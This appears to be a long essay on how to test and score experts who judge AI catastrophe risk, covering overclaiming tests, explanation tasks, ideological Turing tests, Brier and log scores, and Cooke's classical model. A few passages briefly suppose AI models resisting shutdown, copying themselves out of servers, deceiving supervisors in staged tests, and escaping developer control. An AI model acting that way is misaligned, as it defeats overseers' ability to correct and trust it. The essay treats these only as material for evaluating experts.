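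Ballantyne calls a question hybridized if answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields. How likely AI is to cause human extinction is surely such a question, since the answer depends on how models learn, how well companies can secure them, what governments do and how to turn all of this into a probability. Every panelist is therefore likely to be trespassing on some part of it. Ballantyne thinks that people who realize this should become less confident, unless they can show that the other field has nothing relevant to add, that their own evidence settles the question, or that their skills carry over.

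He doubts that trespassers can often show any of these. Someone who thinks her field has settled the question has to explain why everyone else is still arguing about it. Skills sometimes carry over. In one experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than other boys when the experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. But people also apply skills where they don't belong. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters answered with a number. An engineer might treat an AI that resists correction as an ordinary software bug, and a philosopher might treat a language model as a perfectly rational agent, because problems in their own fields work that way.

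Ballantyne suggests that experts learn the other field, work with someone who knows it, or answer only the part of the question that their expertise covers. Experts can also make their claims conditional. A security specialist who has never studied how models acquire goals could say, "If a model tried to copy itself out of this company's servers, it would probably succeed." A commissioner can use that answer without asking her to estimate the chance of extinction.

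But someone has to decide who is trespassing, as Noah Smith objects in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*. Safety researchers and machine learning professors would each count many of the other group as trespassers if it were left to them.

A sceptic can also reply that knowing a field's vocabulary doesn't show that its claims are true. Ballantyne admits that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks, but he still rejects astrology because he thinks its methods are unreliable. A sceptic could say the same about theories of AI takeover, and a worried researcher could say it about engineers' confidence in their safeguards. This is a good reply, but the person making it has to know something about the field, because outsiders can easily call a field worthless and be wrong. A sceptic who says "instrumental convergence assumes an agent that pursues a goal steadily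 over time, and I don't think these models are like that" has understood the argument. A sceptic who says "computers don't want things" may not have understood it, because the argument doesn't require an AI to have feelings or a fear of death.

In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley defend epistemic trespassers, people who make judgments outside their expertise, more often than most philosophers do. But they require a trespasser to know whose opinions to take seriously, and how. So a fair knowledge test should ask panelists to state and use both sides' ideas, and give no marks for believing them.

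### Invented terms

Panelists may claim to know a term they don't, either because they are bluffing or because they sincerely believe they know it. Organisers can catch both by mixing invented terms with real ones. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) asked people to rate their familiarity with 150 names, events, products and other items, 30 of which did not exist. In the first study, 137 students claimed at least slight familiarity with 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones.

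If H is the share of real terms that someone claims to know and F the share of invented ones, then

accuracy = z(H) − z(F)

claiming bias = ½ × (z(H) + z(F)),

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Accuracy measures how well the person tells real terms from invented ones, and bias measures how readily they claim to know things. Suppose two panelists rate 30 real terms and 10 invented ones.

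| Panelist | Real terms claimed | Invented terms claimed | Accuracy | Claiming bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 24 | 1 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Tom | 27 | 6 | 1.03 | 0.77 |

Tom would score higher on a questionnaire with only real terms. Including the invented terms shows that Carla is clearly better at telling real terms from invented ones. Since z is undefined for shares of 0 or 1, organisers usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before calculating the shares.

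In the first study by Paulhus and colleagues, students with higher accuracy tended to do better on an IQ test, and students with a higher claiming bias tended to be more narcissistic. Warning people about the invented items made them claim less. But students asked to make a good impression claimed more, even though they knew some items were fake. A panelist who wants to be hired has a similar incentive to make a good impression.

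People who feel like experts are especially prone to claiming knowledge they don't have. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked 100 people about 15 financial terms, three of them invented, such as "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The psychologists also gave some people an easy geography quiz, which made them feel knowledgeable. These people were then more likely than others to claim knowledge of places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*. Real expertise gives modest protection, according to the same three psychologists' analysis of 17 studies, summarised in a journal's newsletter,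 OBHDP (2024).

In later experiments by the same team, described in OBHDP (2025), people claimed to know more invented terms when the real terms around them were familiar. If engineers got a list of well-known engineering terms and philosophers got a list of obscure philosophical ones, the engineers might overclaim more for that reason alone. Everyone should therefore get the same list, with easy and hard terms from both fields. AI researchers also coin terms constantly, so the organisers should search for each invented term shortly before the test to check that no one has started using it.

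Testing whether panelists claim to know invented terms can't replace checking the probabilities they give. *Teasing Apart Overclaiming, Overconfidence, and Socially Desirable Responding* (2019), a study of 798 people, found that overclaiming is distinct from overconfidence and the other signs of an inflated self-image that it measured.

### Explaining how something works

A panelist can recognize every real term and still not know how anything works. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a simple way that Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found to expose this. Participants learned what shallow, partial and deep understanding look like on a scale from 1 to 7, then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work and rated themselves again. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism,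 read an expert's explanation and gave another rating.

People rated their understanding of things lower after trying to explain them. This illusion of explanatory depth was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* proposes that this may be partly because people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts make it work. An engineer who has trained fifty models knows a lot about how to train them, but she may not be able to explain why a model that behaved well in training would behave well elsewhere.

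Experts also overestimate their understanding, sometimes of their own subject. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), people with more education accurately judged their general ability to explain things, but overrated their ability to explain topics in the area they had studied, apparently because they hadn't noticed how much detail they had forgotten. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that scientists usually overestimate their understanding, even of linear regression, the method of fitting a straight line to data. They also describe how Isaac Newton correctly worked out which of three dice outcomes was the most probable, but explained it with an argument that would have given wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem.

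Newton's mistake suggests a follow-up question for panelists. After a panelist explains how a company would stop a misbehaving model, the organizers can change one detail and ask what would happen if, for example, the model were also writing the company's monitoring software. Someone who has only memorized an explanation will probably struggle to answer. Worried panelists should get the same kind of question. If one says that an AI could escape human control, the organizers can ask her to explain how, step by step, and then ask what would change if the model couldn't connect to the internet.

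Nobody fully understands how large models come to behave as they do, so an honest expert's self-rating may drop a long way, and this does not count against them. A panelist whose rating stays at 7 despite large gaps in their explanation is more worrying. Spotting those gaps requires a competent reader, so this test is harder to mark than a list of terms.

### Stating the other side's case

Panelists who think their opponents are foolish may never have understood them. An ideological Turing test checks this by asking people to argue for a view they reject and seeing whether its supporters accept the arguments. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, tried it on veganism, Brexit and Covid vaccines. They had 600 people each write three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated how far they agreed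 with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. Ten people from each side rated every reason. A writer passed if people on the other side agreed with the writer's imitation at least as much as with reasons written by their own side.

Brand and colleagues found high levels of mutual understanding on all three topics. People who passed were also less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. But the task was fairly easy. For example, someone who knows nothing about vaccines could still think of "I am scared of needles" as a reason for refusing one. The researchers also rewrote the answers in the first person and removed sarcastic remarks, which would have given some writers away.

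An AI safety panel should ask its members for a full argument, not a one-line reason. A panelist who rates the risk low could write 200 words on why a well-informed person might put it at 30%, and one who rates it high could do the same for 0.1%. Ten people who hold the view being argued would then rate each argument, mixed in with arguments by people who really hold it. The organisers should not set the pass mark at the average rating of the genuine arguments, because about half of the real believers would fail. *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025) describes another version, in which people debate or write as their opponents and earn rewards for convincing a judge. A debate is probably harder to fake, because the panelist must answer objections as an opponent would.

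Passing the test shows that a panelist knows what the other side thinks, but he may still be wrong to reject their view. Some people will fail because they write badly, so the organisers could let them give the argument aloud.

### A short test for both camps

A commissioner could combine these methods in a test of about two hours. The questions below come in pairs, so worried and sceptical panelists both have to handle ideas and results they might prefer to ignore.

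| Task | Example | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize terms | Rate your familiarity with 40 terms: 15 from AI safety, 15 from machine learning and 10 invented, half in the style of each field. | Claims to know many real terms and few invented ones |
| State a worried argument | Why might an AI built only to prove theorems resist being switched off? | It can't prove theorems once it is off. The argument needs no malice or fear of death. |
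| State a sceptical argument | How could someone accept that reasoning and still doubt that today's models will resist? | The reasoning assumes a system that pursues a goal steadily over time, and today's models may not do so. |
| Interpret an alarming result | A model deceived its supervisors in 12 of 100 runs of a staged test. How often does it deceive its users? | The test can't say, because ordinary use may differ greatly from the staged situation. |
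| Interpret a reassuring result | Another model deceived nobody in 100 runs. Does it deceive people less than 1% of the time? | Not necessarily. A model that deceives in 1% of runs would get through 100 runs without doing so about 37% of the time, and it may behave differently outside the test. |
| Explain two mechanisms | Explain step by step how an AI could escape its developer's control, and how the developer could notice and stop it. Rate your understanding before and after. | Connected steps, an admission of which ones are uncertain, and a sensible reply when the organisers change a detail |
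| State the opposing case | Write 200 words for the view of AI risk furthest from your own. | An argument that people who hold the view accept |

One worried researcher and one sceptical researcher should write the questions together and agree on the model answers before anyone takes the test. They should drop a question if they can't agree on its answer, but not just because one camp does badly on it, since the test is meant to find real gaps in knowledge. Two markers, one from each camp, can then grade the written answers without seeing the panelists' names or their estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

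The commissioner should look at the result for each task instead of a single total. A panelist who interprets experiments well but can't explain how a developer would stop a misbehaving model may still be the right person to review experiments. Panelists should take the test under supervision and without AI help, because a current chatbot could answer most of it.

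## Scoring the probabilities experts give

A panelist can pass a knowledge test and still turn what she knows into bad probabilities. Organisers can detect this by comparing her forecasts with what happens, but only if she gives numbers. "AI might cause a disaster within ten years" and "fears of an AI disaster are overblown" are both compatible with a disaster happening or not happening.

Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on the context. Forecasters who are wrong can say that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. Tetlock gives an example in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq had predicted that troops would find weapons of mass destruction. When nobody found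 any, some supporters asked for patience and others said that Iraqi officials had moved the weapons to Syria. Someone who predicted that an AI model would have escaped its developer's control by now could say that one nearly did, and someone who predicted that AI progress would stall could say that it still will.

Vague words also make it hard for a ministry to weigh costs and benefits, because it can't calculate expected deaths from a word like "might". Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) make a similar point about intelligence reports in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. Probabilities solve these problems, but luck can make any single forecast look good or bad, so organisers need to score many forecasts and average the scores.

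### Two scores that reward honesty

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Some researchers add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", as *Calibration in Context* (2026) does. This doubles every score, so published Brier scores can be compared directly only if they use the same version.

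The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. Adding the scores for several events is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. So if the events are independent, the forecaster with the lowest total gave the highest probability to the whole list of actual outcomes, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains.

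Both scores are strictly proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score only if they state the probability they really believe. Glenn Brier himself remarked that forecasters could not game his score, according to *Classifier Calibration* (2021). To see why, suppose a panelist believes an event has probability q but states p. Her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

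Her choice of p doesn't affect the first part, q(1 − q). The second part is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only if p = q. If she believes 30%, she expects a score of 0.21 if she says 30% and 0.25 if she says 10% to sound reassuring. Her expected logarithmic score is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), whose slope is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p). The slope is zero only at p = q, so she again expects the best score when she reports what she believes.

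Other scores that look just as sensible can encourage lying. Suppose the organisers score panelists by the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. A panelist who believes 30% and reports a probability p then expects a penalty of 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p = 0.3 + 0.4p, so she does best by saying 0%. If the organisers count only whether she was on the right side of 50%, she loses nothing by saying 1% instead of 30%.

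Organisers can also weaken a proper score's incentive for honesty by giving a prize only to the winner. Suppose two panelists both believe that an event is 30% likely, and whoever scores better on it gets a contract. If the first says 30%, the second can say 10% and have a 70% chance of winning the contract. Paying people according to their scores is safer than paying them according to their ranks.

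The Brier and logarithmic scores penalize extreme forecasts very differently. If a disaster happens, someone who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 0.9801 and someone who gave it 0.01% gets 0.9998, which is nearly the same. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The logarithmic score is therefore better at separating forecasts of rare events, but a single 0% for something that happens makes the penalty infinite.

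### Calibration and resolution

A Brier score mixes several things that a commissioner would want to know separately. Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it, according to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026). Put all the forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. If group k has n forecasts of probability p, a share s of its events happen, and the share for all N events together is b, then

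Brier score = Σ n(p − s)²/N − Σ n(s − b)²/N + b(1 − b),

where Σ means adding up over the groups. The first term is the calibration error, or how far the stated probabilities are from what happened. The second is resolution, which is how far the forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not. The last is the base uncertainty of the questions, and it is the same for everyone who answers them. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score splits in a similar way.

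Suppose four experts forecast the same ten events, of which three happen.

- Expert A says 30% every time.
- Expert B says 60% for five events, of which three happen, and 0% for the other five.
- Expert C picks out the same five events as B, but says 95% for them and 5% for the rest.
- Expert D also says 95% five times and 5% five times, but two of his 95% events happen and one of his 5% events does.

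| Expert | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.0625 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.1825 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.1625 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.3625 | 1.23 |

Three of the five events (60%) to which C gave a 95% chance happened, and none of the five to which C gave a 5% chance did. C's calibration error is therefore (5 × 0.35² + 5 × 0.05²)/10 = 0.0625. The resolution is (5 × 0.3² + 5 × 0.3²)/10 = 0.09, so C's Brier score is 0.0625 − 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.1825.

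C has a better Brier score than A, so a commissioner who looked only at that column would prefer C and might then trust him when he says 95%. A calibration table would show her that his 95% estimates are unreliable.

| C's forecast | Number of events | Number that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 5% | 5 | 0 | 0% |

Five forecasts is a small sample, but someone whose 95% confidence was justified would miss two or more out of five only about 2% of the time. C can tell likely events from unlikely ones, which A didn't try to do, but he is much too confident. His two confident misses hurt his logarithmic score so much that he does worse than A. If he had said 60% and 0%, he would have matched B.

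D comes closest to unrecognized incompetence. His resolution is almost zero, so he has little skill at these questions, and his calibration error is large, so he doesn't seem to realize how little he knows. A has no resolution either, but anyone who relies on A's 30% will be right about how often such events happen. A commissioner can use A's forecasts as long as she doesn't take their good calibration as evidence that A can tell which events are more likely.

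In practice, experts give forecasts such as 83% or 71%, so the organisers have to group similar forecasts, for example everything from 80% to 90%. How the score splits into its terms then depends partly on where they set the group boundaries. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) reports that statisticians still dispute the exact form of the terms, and proposes a method that chooses the groups automatically. With a few dozen forecasts, the simplest approach is to use three or four wide groups and fix them before seeing any results.

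### Scoring ranges

Many questions about AI have a numerical answer, such as the best score on a benchmark next December. A panelist can answer each one with a range that she is 90% sure contains the true value, and the organisers can later count how many of her ranges do. If she gives 20 ranges, about 18 should contain the true value. If only 11 do, her coverage is 55% and she is overprecise.

Coverage that low is common, even among professionals. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from executives over ten years. The executives' 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. Because they were all forecasting the same market, one crash could make hundreds of them miss at once, so this is weaker evidence than forecasts on 13,300 separate questions would be. But executives who were badly calibrated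 about the market were similarly badly calibrated about their own firms, which suggests that poor calibration carries over between related topics.

The same forecasters can give good ranges for the next year and bad ones for later years. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) described an analysis of a long-running survey of professional economic forecasters by Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog. The forecasters' stated uncertainty matched the size of their errors up to about a year ahead, but they were overconfident about longer periods. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reported another analysis of the same survey, covering 16,559 forecasts since 1968. The economists were on average 53% confident and right 23% of the time, and even when they were 100% confident they were right only two-thirds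 of the time. This analysis counts a near miss as a failure, whereas the first treats it as a small error. Under either measure, a panelist's good coverage on questions about the next six months isn't enough reason to trust the ranges she gives for 2040.

Counting alone is easy to cheat. To get exactly 90% coverage, a panelist could give nine ranges so wide that they can't miss and one so narrow that it almost certainly will. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recommend the interval score, which takes account of width as well. For a 90% range it is

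width + 20 × the distance by which the truth falls outside the range.

Suppose the best benchmark score is 70. The range 60 to 80 gets a penalty of 20 points, and the useless range 0 to 100 gets 100. The overprecise range 74 to 76 gets 82, which is 2 for its width plus 20 for each of the 4 points by which it misses. Organisers should measure all the quantities on comparable scales before averaging the penalties, or the questions with the biggest numbers will dominate. Roger Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their scores, instead tests whether the truth falls in each part of an expert's ranges as often as it should. The result is called statistical accuracy.

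### How scores can mislead

Almost anyone can score well on easy questions. If 5 out of 100 events happen, someone who says 5% every time gets a Brier score of 0.0475, much better than B's 0.12, without distinguishing the events that happen from those that don't. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn against directly comparing scores from different sets of questions. Panelists could get good scores by repeating a safe prediction every month, such as that AI models will improve (if they are worried about AI) or that no AI disaster will kill a million people (if they are sceptical).

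A skill score partly corrects for difficulty by comparing forecasters with someone who states the base rate every time:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / Brier score of the base rate).

The skill score is 0.43 for B, 0.13 for C, −0.73 for D, and 0 for both A and the person who always said 5%. But Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper, so forecasters can sometimes gain by misreporting their probabilities, although the gain becomes negligible with many questions. It is better to give everyone the same questions in the first place.

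With few questions, a worse forecaster can outscore a better one by luck. Suppose each event has a true chance of 30%, and a competent forecaster always says 30% while a rival always says 0%. The rival gets the better Brier score 70% of the time with one question, 15% of the time with ten and less than 1% of the time with fifty. These figures assume independent events. Ten questions about the same unreleased model may all go the same way, in which case they provide little more evidence than one. Luck also makes it risky to single out the worst-looking person on a large panel. If 20 well-calibrated panelists each make five 95% forecasts, there is a 37% chance that at least one of them will look as overconfident as C. The number of questions needed depends on how small a difference the commissioner needs to detect.

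Forecasters who choose which questions to answer, and when, can skip the ones they find hard and wait for more information. In the tournament that Moore and colleagues studied, forecasts became more accurate as news came in, so someone who answers the day before the deadline has a large advantage over someone who answered much earlier. Organisers can prevent both by requiring every panelist to answer every question on the same day.

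If the rules for resolving a question are vague, experts can disagree about whether a forecast came true, even when it was given as a number. For example, if the question is "Will an AI system cause serious harm by the end of 2027?" and a large fraud involving AI occurs, worried panelists may say yes and sceptics no. A better question would ask whether a national regulator will publish a finding by 31 December 2027 that an AI system's actions led to at least one death. The organisers also have to name the regulators, appoint someone to settle doubtful cases and decide what to do if an investigation is still open. However, the answer to this question depends partly on how fast regulators work, so an expert who is right about AI could still score badly by misjudging the regulators.

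### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known evidence that a good reputation doesn't guarantee accuracy comes from a study of political forecasts that Tetlock began in the 1980s. He recruited 284 experts, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and promised them anonymity. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that, for a typical question, the experts rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. They made about 28,000 predictions. Colvin (2006), in *Ditch the 'Experts'*, gives the number as 82,361, probably because he counted the probability for each outcome separately.

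Gardner and Tetlock (2011) write in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the experts did, on average, slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Qualifications and access to secret information made no difference. Moore and colleagues report that experts who forecast outside their own field were no less accurate than the specialists. Events that the experts called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, so many of them had C's problem.

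The experts in Tetlock's study of political forecasting easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Commentators rarely mention this result, as Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, and people often conclude that experts know no more than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Gardner and Tetlock think that knowledge improves political forecasts up to about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper, and that a doctorate or a Nobel Prize adds very little. If AI is similar, organisers should use a knowledge test to exclude people who know too little, not to rank those who know plenty.

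Colvin reports that the more famous experts forecast worse, and Gardner and Tetlock say that thinking style also mattered. Colvin therefore exaggerates in calling fame the only consistent difference between good and bad forecasters. "Hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big idea and often called things certain or impossible, did worse than random guessing. "Foxes", who drew on many ideas and often changed direction with a "however", did better than random guessing and sometimes beat the simple rules. Hedgehogs held all kinds of political views, and they included people who expected environmental collapse and people who expected a boom. People who are certain that AI will destroy humanity could easily be hedgehogs, and so could people who are certain that it won't.

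In a passage from Tetlock's book that Stafforini quotes, experts who weighed both sides were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). The link with prominence is modest. By the formula in the section on self-ratings, the more balanced of two randomly chosen experts would be the less prominent one about 59% of the time. Tetlock thinks journalists and confident experts seek each other out. A commissioner therefore shouldn't treat fame as evidence for or against a panelist's accuracy.

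The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out questions that experts would find too easy. Caplan is right, so the study shows that experts are overconfident about disputed questions, not that they are wrong about what their field has settled. But his objection gives little reason to trust expert judgments about AI catastrophe, which is a highly disputed question. A more hopeful objection is that Tetlock's experts had no training in probability, no reward for accuracy and little timely feedback.

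Tetlock and his colleagues later supplied some of what was missing, through a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence community. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions, and found that confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3%, and by 1% among people who had worked in teams and had about an hour of training. Each year the organisers put the most accurate 2% into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Their scores didn't get worse the following year, as they should have if these people had merely been lucky. The teams and the flattering title may explain some of this, and Tetlock and colleagues say they still need to test how well the same people would have done without them.

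## Seed questions and Cooke's classical model

The tournament that identified the superforecasters ran for several years and used hundreds of questions, but a ministry that wants advice from ten busy experts may get only a day with each of them. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model for panels like this. He and two colleagues first proposed it in 1988, and researchers have since used it with more than a hundred panels, on subjects such as nuclear accidents, volcanoes and food poisoning. The experts answer both the target questions and a set of seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. The organisers then score the seed answers and use the scores to weight each expert's target answers.

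*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a panel in which 48 experts on food poisoning estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. Organisers ask such questions to see whether an expert's range is wide enough to contain the true figure and narrow enough to be useful. They don't expect experts to know the figure itself.

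### Choosing the questions

The best seeds are predictions about the same subject as the target question, because nobody can remember or look up the answers. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the example of a panel that meets in November to estimate how many European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. Its seeds are the figures for recent years, which the World Health Organization will publish in December. If organisers can't find seeds like these, they can use unpublished data on the same subject or predictions about a neighbouring one. Past facts about a neighbouring subject are a last resort.

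Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, warn against general-knowledge seed questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts answer them no better than other people and experts' scores on them don't predict how well they do in their own field. Seed questions should also take the same form as the target questions. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of judgment carries over to another. They mention studies in which experts who gave better ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

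The classical model is difficult to apply to AI risk because it usually deals with quantities, such as a number of deaths or a benchmark score, while "How likely is an AI catastrophe?" is about the probability of a yes-or-no event. Cooke also proposed a version for such events, but few people have used it and it needs many more seed questions. Hanea and Nane advise against mixing the two kinds of question in one study. A panelist's score on the ranges she gives for quantities is therefore only indirect evidence about her probability of catastrophe.

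Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane now advise at least 15. They also suggest that one or two specialists help write and test the questions. Those specialists can't then sit on the panel.

### Counting the bins

For each question, an expert gives three values. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance of falling below the second and a 95% chance of falling below the third. If she answers 40, 60 and 80 for next year's best score on a benchmark, her 90% range is 40 to 80 and she thinks the score is as likely to be above 60 as below.

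The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If she is calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle bins and 5% in the highest. These expected shares are p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The organisers count the shares s that actually fell in each bin over N questions and calculate

I = Σ s ln(s/p),

where an empty bin counts as zero. I is zero if the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, and it grows as they move apart. Her statistical accuracy is then

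the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2NI.

If she were calibrated, 2NI would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. There are three because the four shares must add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth. Statistical accuracy is therefore the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A score near 0 means that luck is a poor explanation for her misses.

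Suppose two panelists, Nadia and Victor, answer ten seeds.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Nadia | Victor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |

For Nadia,

I = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.044,

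so 2NI is about 0.89 and her statistical accuracy is about 0.83. For Victor,

I = 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05) = 1.057,

so 2NI is about 21.1 and his statistical accuracy is about 0.0001. Seven of the ten answers fell outside ranges that he was 90% sure of.

Using four bins catches errors that simple coverage misses. Suppose that for a third panelist, one true answer falls below her 5% value and the other nine fall between her 5% and 50% values. Her 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time, but every true answer is below her middle estimate. I is ln 2, 2NI is 13.9, and her statistical accuracy is 0.003. Someone who always overestimates the pace of AI progress could get this result, and someone who always underestimates it could get the mirror image, with the same score.

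Small differences between scores mean little. With ten seeds, Nadia's 0.83 is the highest possible score, because a perfect score would require some bins to contain half an answer. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same ranges for ten seeds, but one gave exactly the right middle value on four of them. She scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because the formula puts an exact hit in the lower of the two middle bins. The chi-squared distribution is also a rough approximation with so few questions. Hanea and Nane therefore treat any score above about 0.05 as good.

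### Information, weights and the cut-off

An expert could avoid misses by giving enormous ranges, so the organisers also score how informative her answers are. They start with a background range that runs from the lowest value anyone on the panel gave to the highest, including the true answer, plus 10% on either side. For a percentage they can use 0 to 100. For each question,

information = Σ f ln(f/r),

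where f is the probability she put in each bin (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05) and r is the share of the background range that the bin covers. An expert who spreads her probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. Her information score is the average over the questions.

If Nadia answers 40, 60 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, her bins cover 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% of it, and her information is 0.56. If Victor answers 68, 70 and 72, his bins cover 68%, 2%, 2% and 28%, and his information is 2.59. The score depends partly on the rest of the panel, because one colleague with a very wide range can stretch the background and raise everyone else's score.

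An expert's weight is proportional to

statistical accuracy × information, if statistical accuracy is at or above a cut-off, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Nadia's and Victor's information scores also average 0.56 and 2.59 over all ten seeds. Without a cut-off, Nadia's combined score is 0.83 × 0.56 = 0.46 and Victor's is 0.0001 × 2.59 = 0.00026, so she gets about 1,800 times his weight. Halving all of Victor's ranges would raise his information score by only about 0.62, because the formula uses a logarithm. To match Nadia's combined score, he would have to halve them more than 7,000 times, even if this caused no further misses. According to Colson and Cooke, information typically differs by a factor of about three within a panel, while statistical accuracy differs by several orders of magnitude.

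To choose the cut-off, the organisers combine the experts' answers using different cut-offs and score each combination on the seeds as if it were another expert. They choose the cut-off whose combination has the highest product of accuracy and information. In *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, Cooke (2016) explains that the weights need a cut-off to reward honesty over many seeds, as a strictly proper score does. He rejects searching directly for the weights that make the combination score highest because, on real data, such weights often had little to do with how well each expert had performed.

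The organisers combine the answers by taking a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If experts with weights of 0.65 and 0.35 give a 20% and a 60% chance that an accident would cost more than a billion dollars, the combined probability is 0.65 × 20% + 0.35 × 60% = 34%. Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges is easier but can produce a range that makes no sense. Cooke and colleagues imagine one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which lies outside both ranges and is as narrow as either. Averaging the probabilities treats both of the original ranges as possible.

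### How real experts score

Victor would not stand out on a real panel. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 and found that only 87 of 320 experts (27%) had a statistical accuracy above 0.05. If all 320 had been calibrated, perhaps 10 to 20 would have scored below 0.05 by chance, but 233 did. More than half of the experts scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. Cooke and colleagues report that about three quarters of the 530 experts in a later collection of 49 studies scored below 0.05.

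The organisers had picked these people for their standing in their fields. Those with low scores did not know how wrong their estimates might be, though they may still have known a lot about fish or volcanoes.

In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts estimated what the lakes would have been like without the species that ships had brought in through the St. Lawrence Seaway, which nobody could observe. The experts also answered 13 seed questions about 2006, such as the weight of fish that commercial boats had landed, and government agencies later published the answers. The best expert's statistical accuracy was 0.45, and the worst expert's was about two in a billion. The worst expert also gave the most informative answers to the target questions, so a reader who took precision as a sign of knowledge would have trusted the least accurate expert.

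Only two of the nine experts received any weight. The weighted combination had a statistical accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for an equal average of all nine. The equal average's 90% ranges were 34% wider, but its middle estimates were similar, so a ministry that wanted only a single best estimate would have gained little from the weights.

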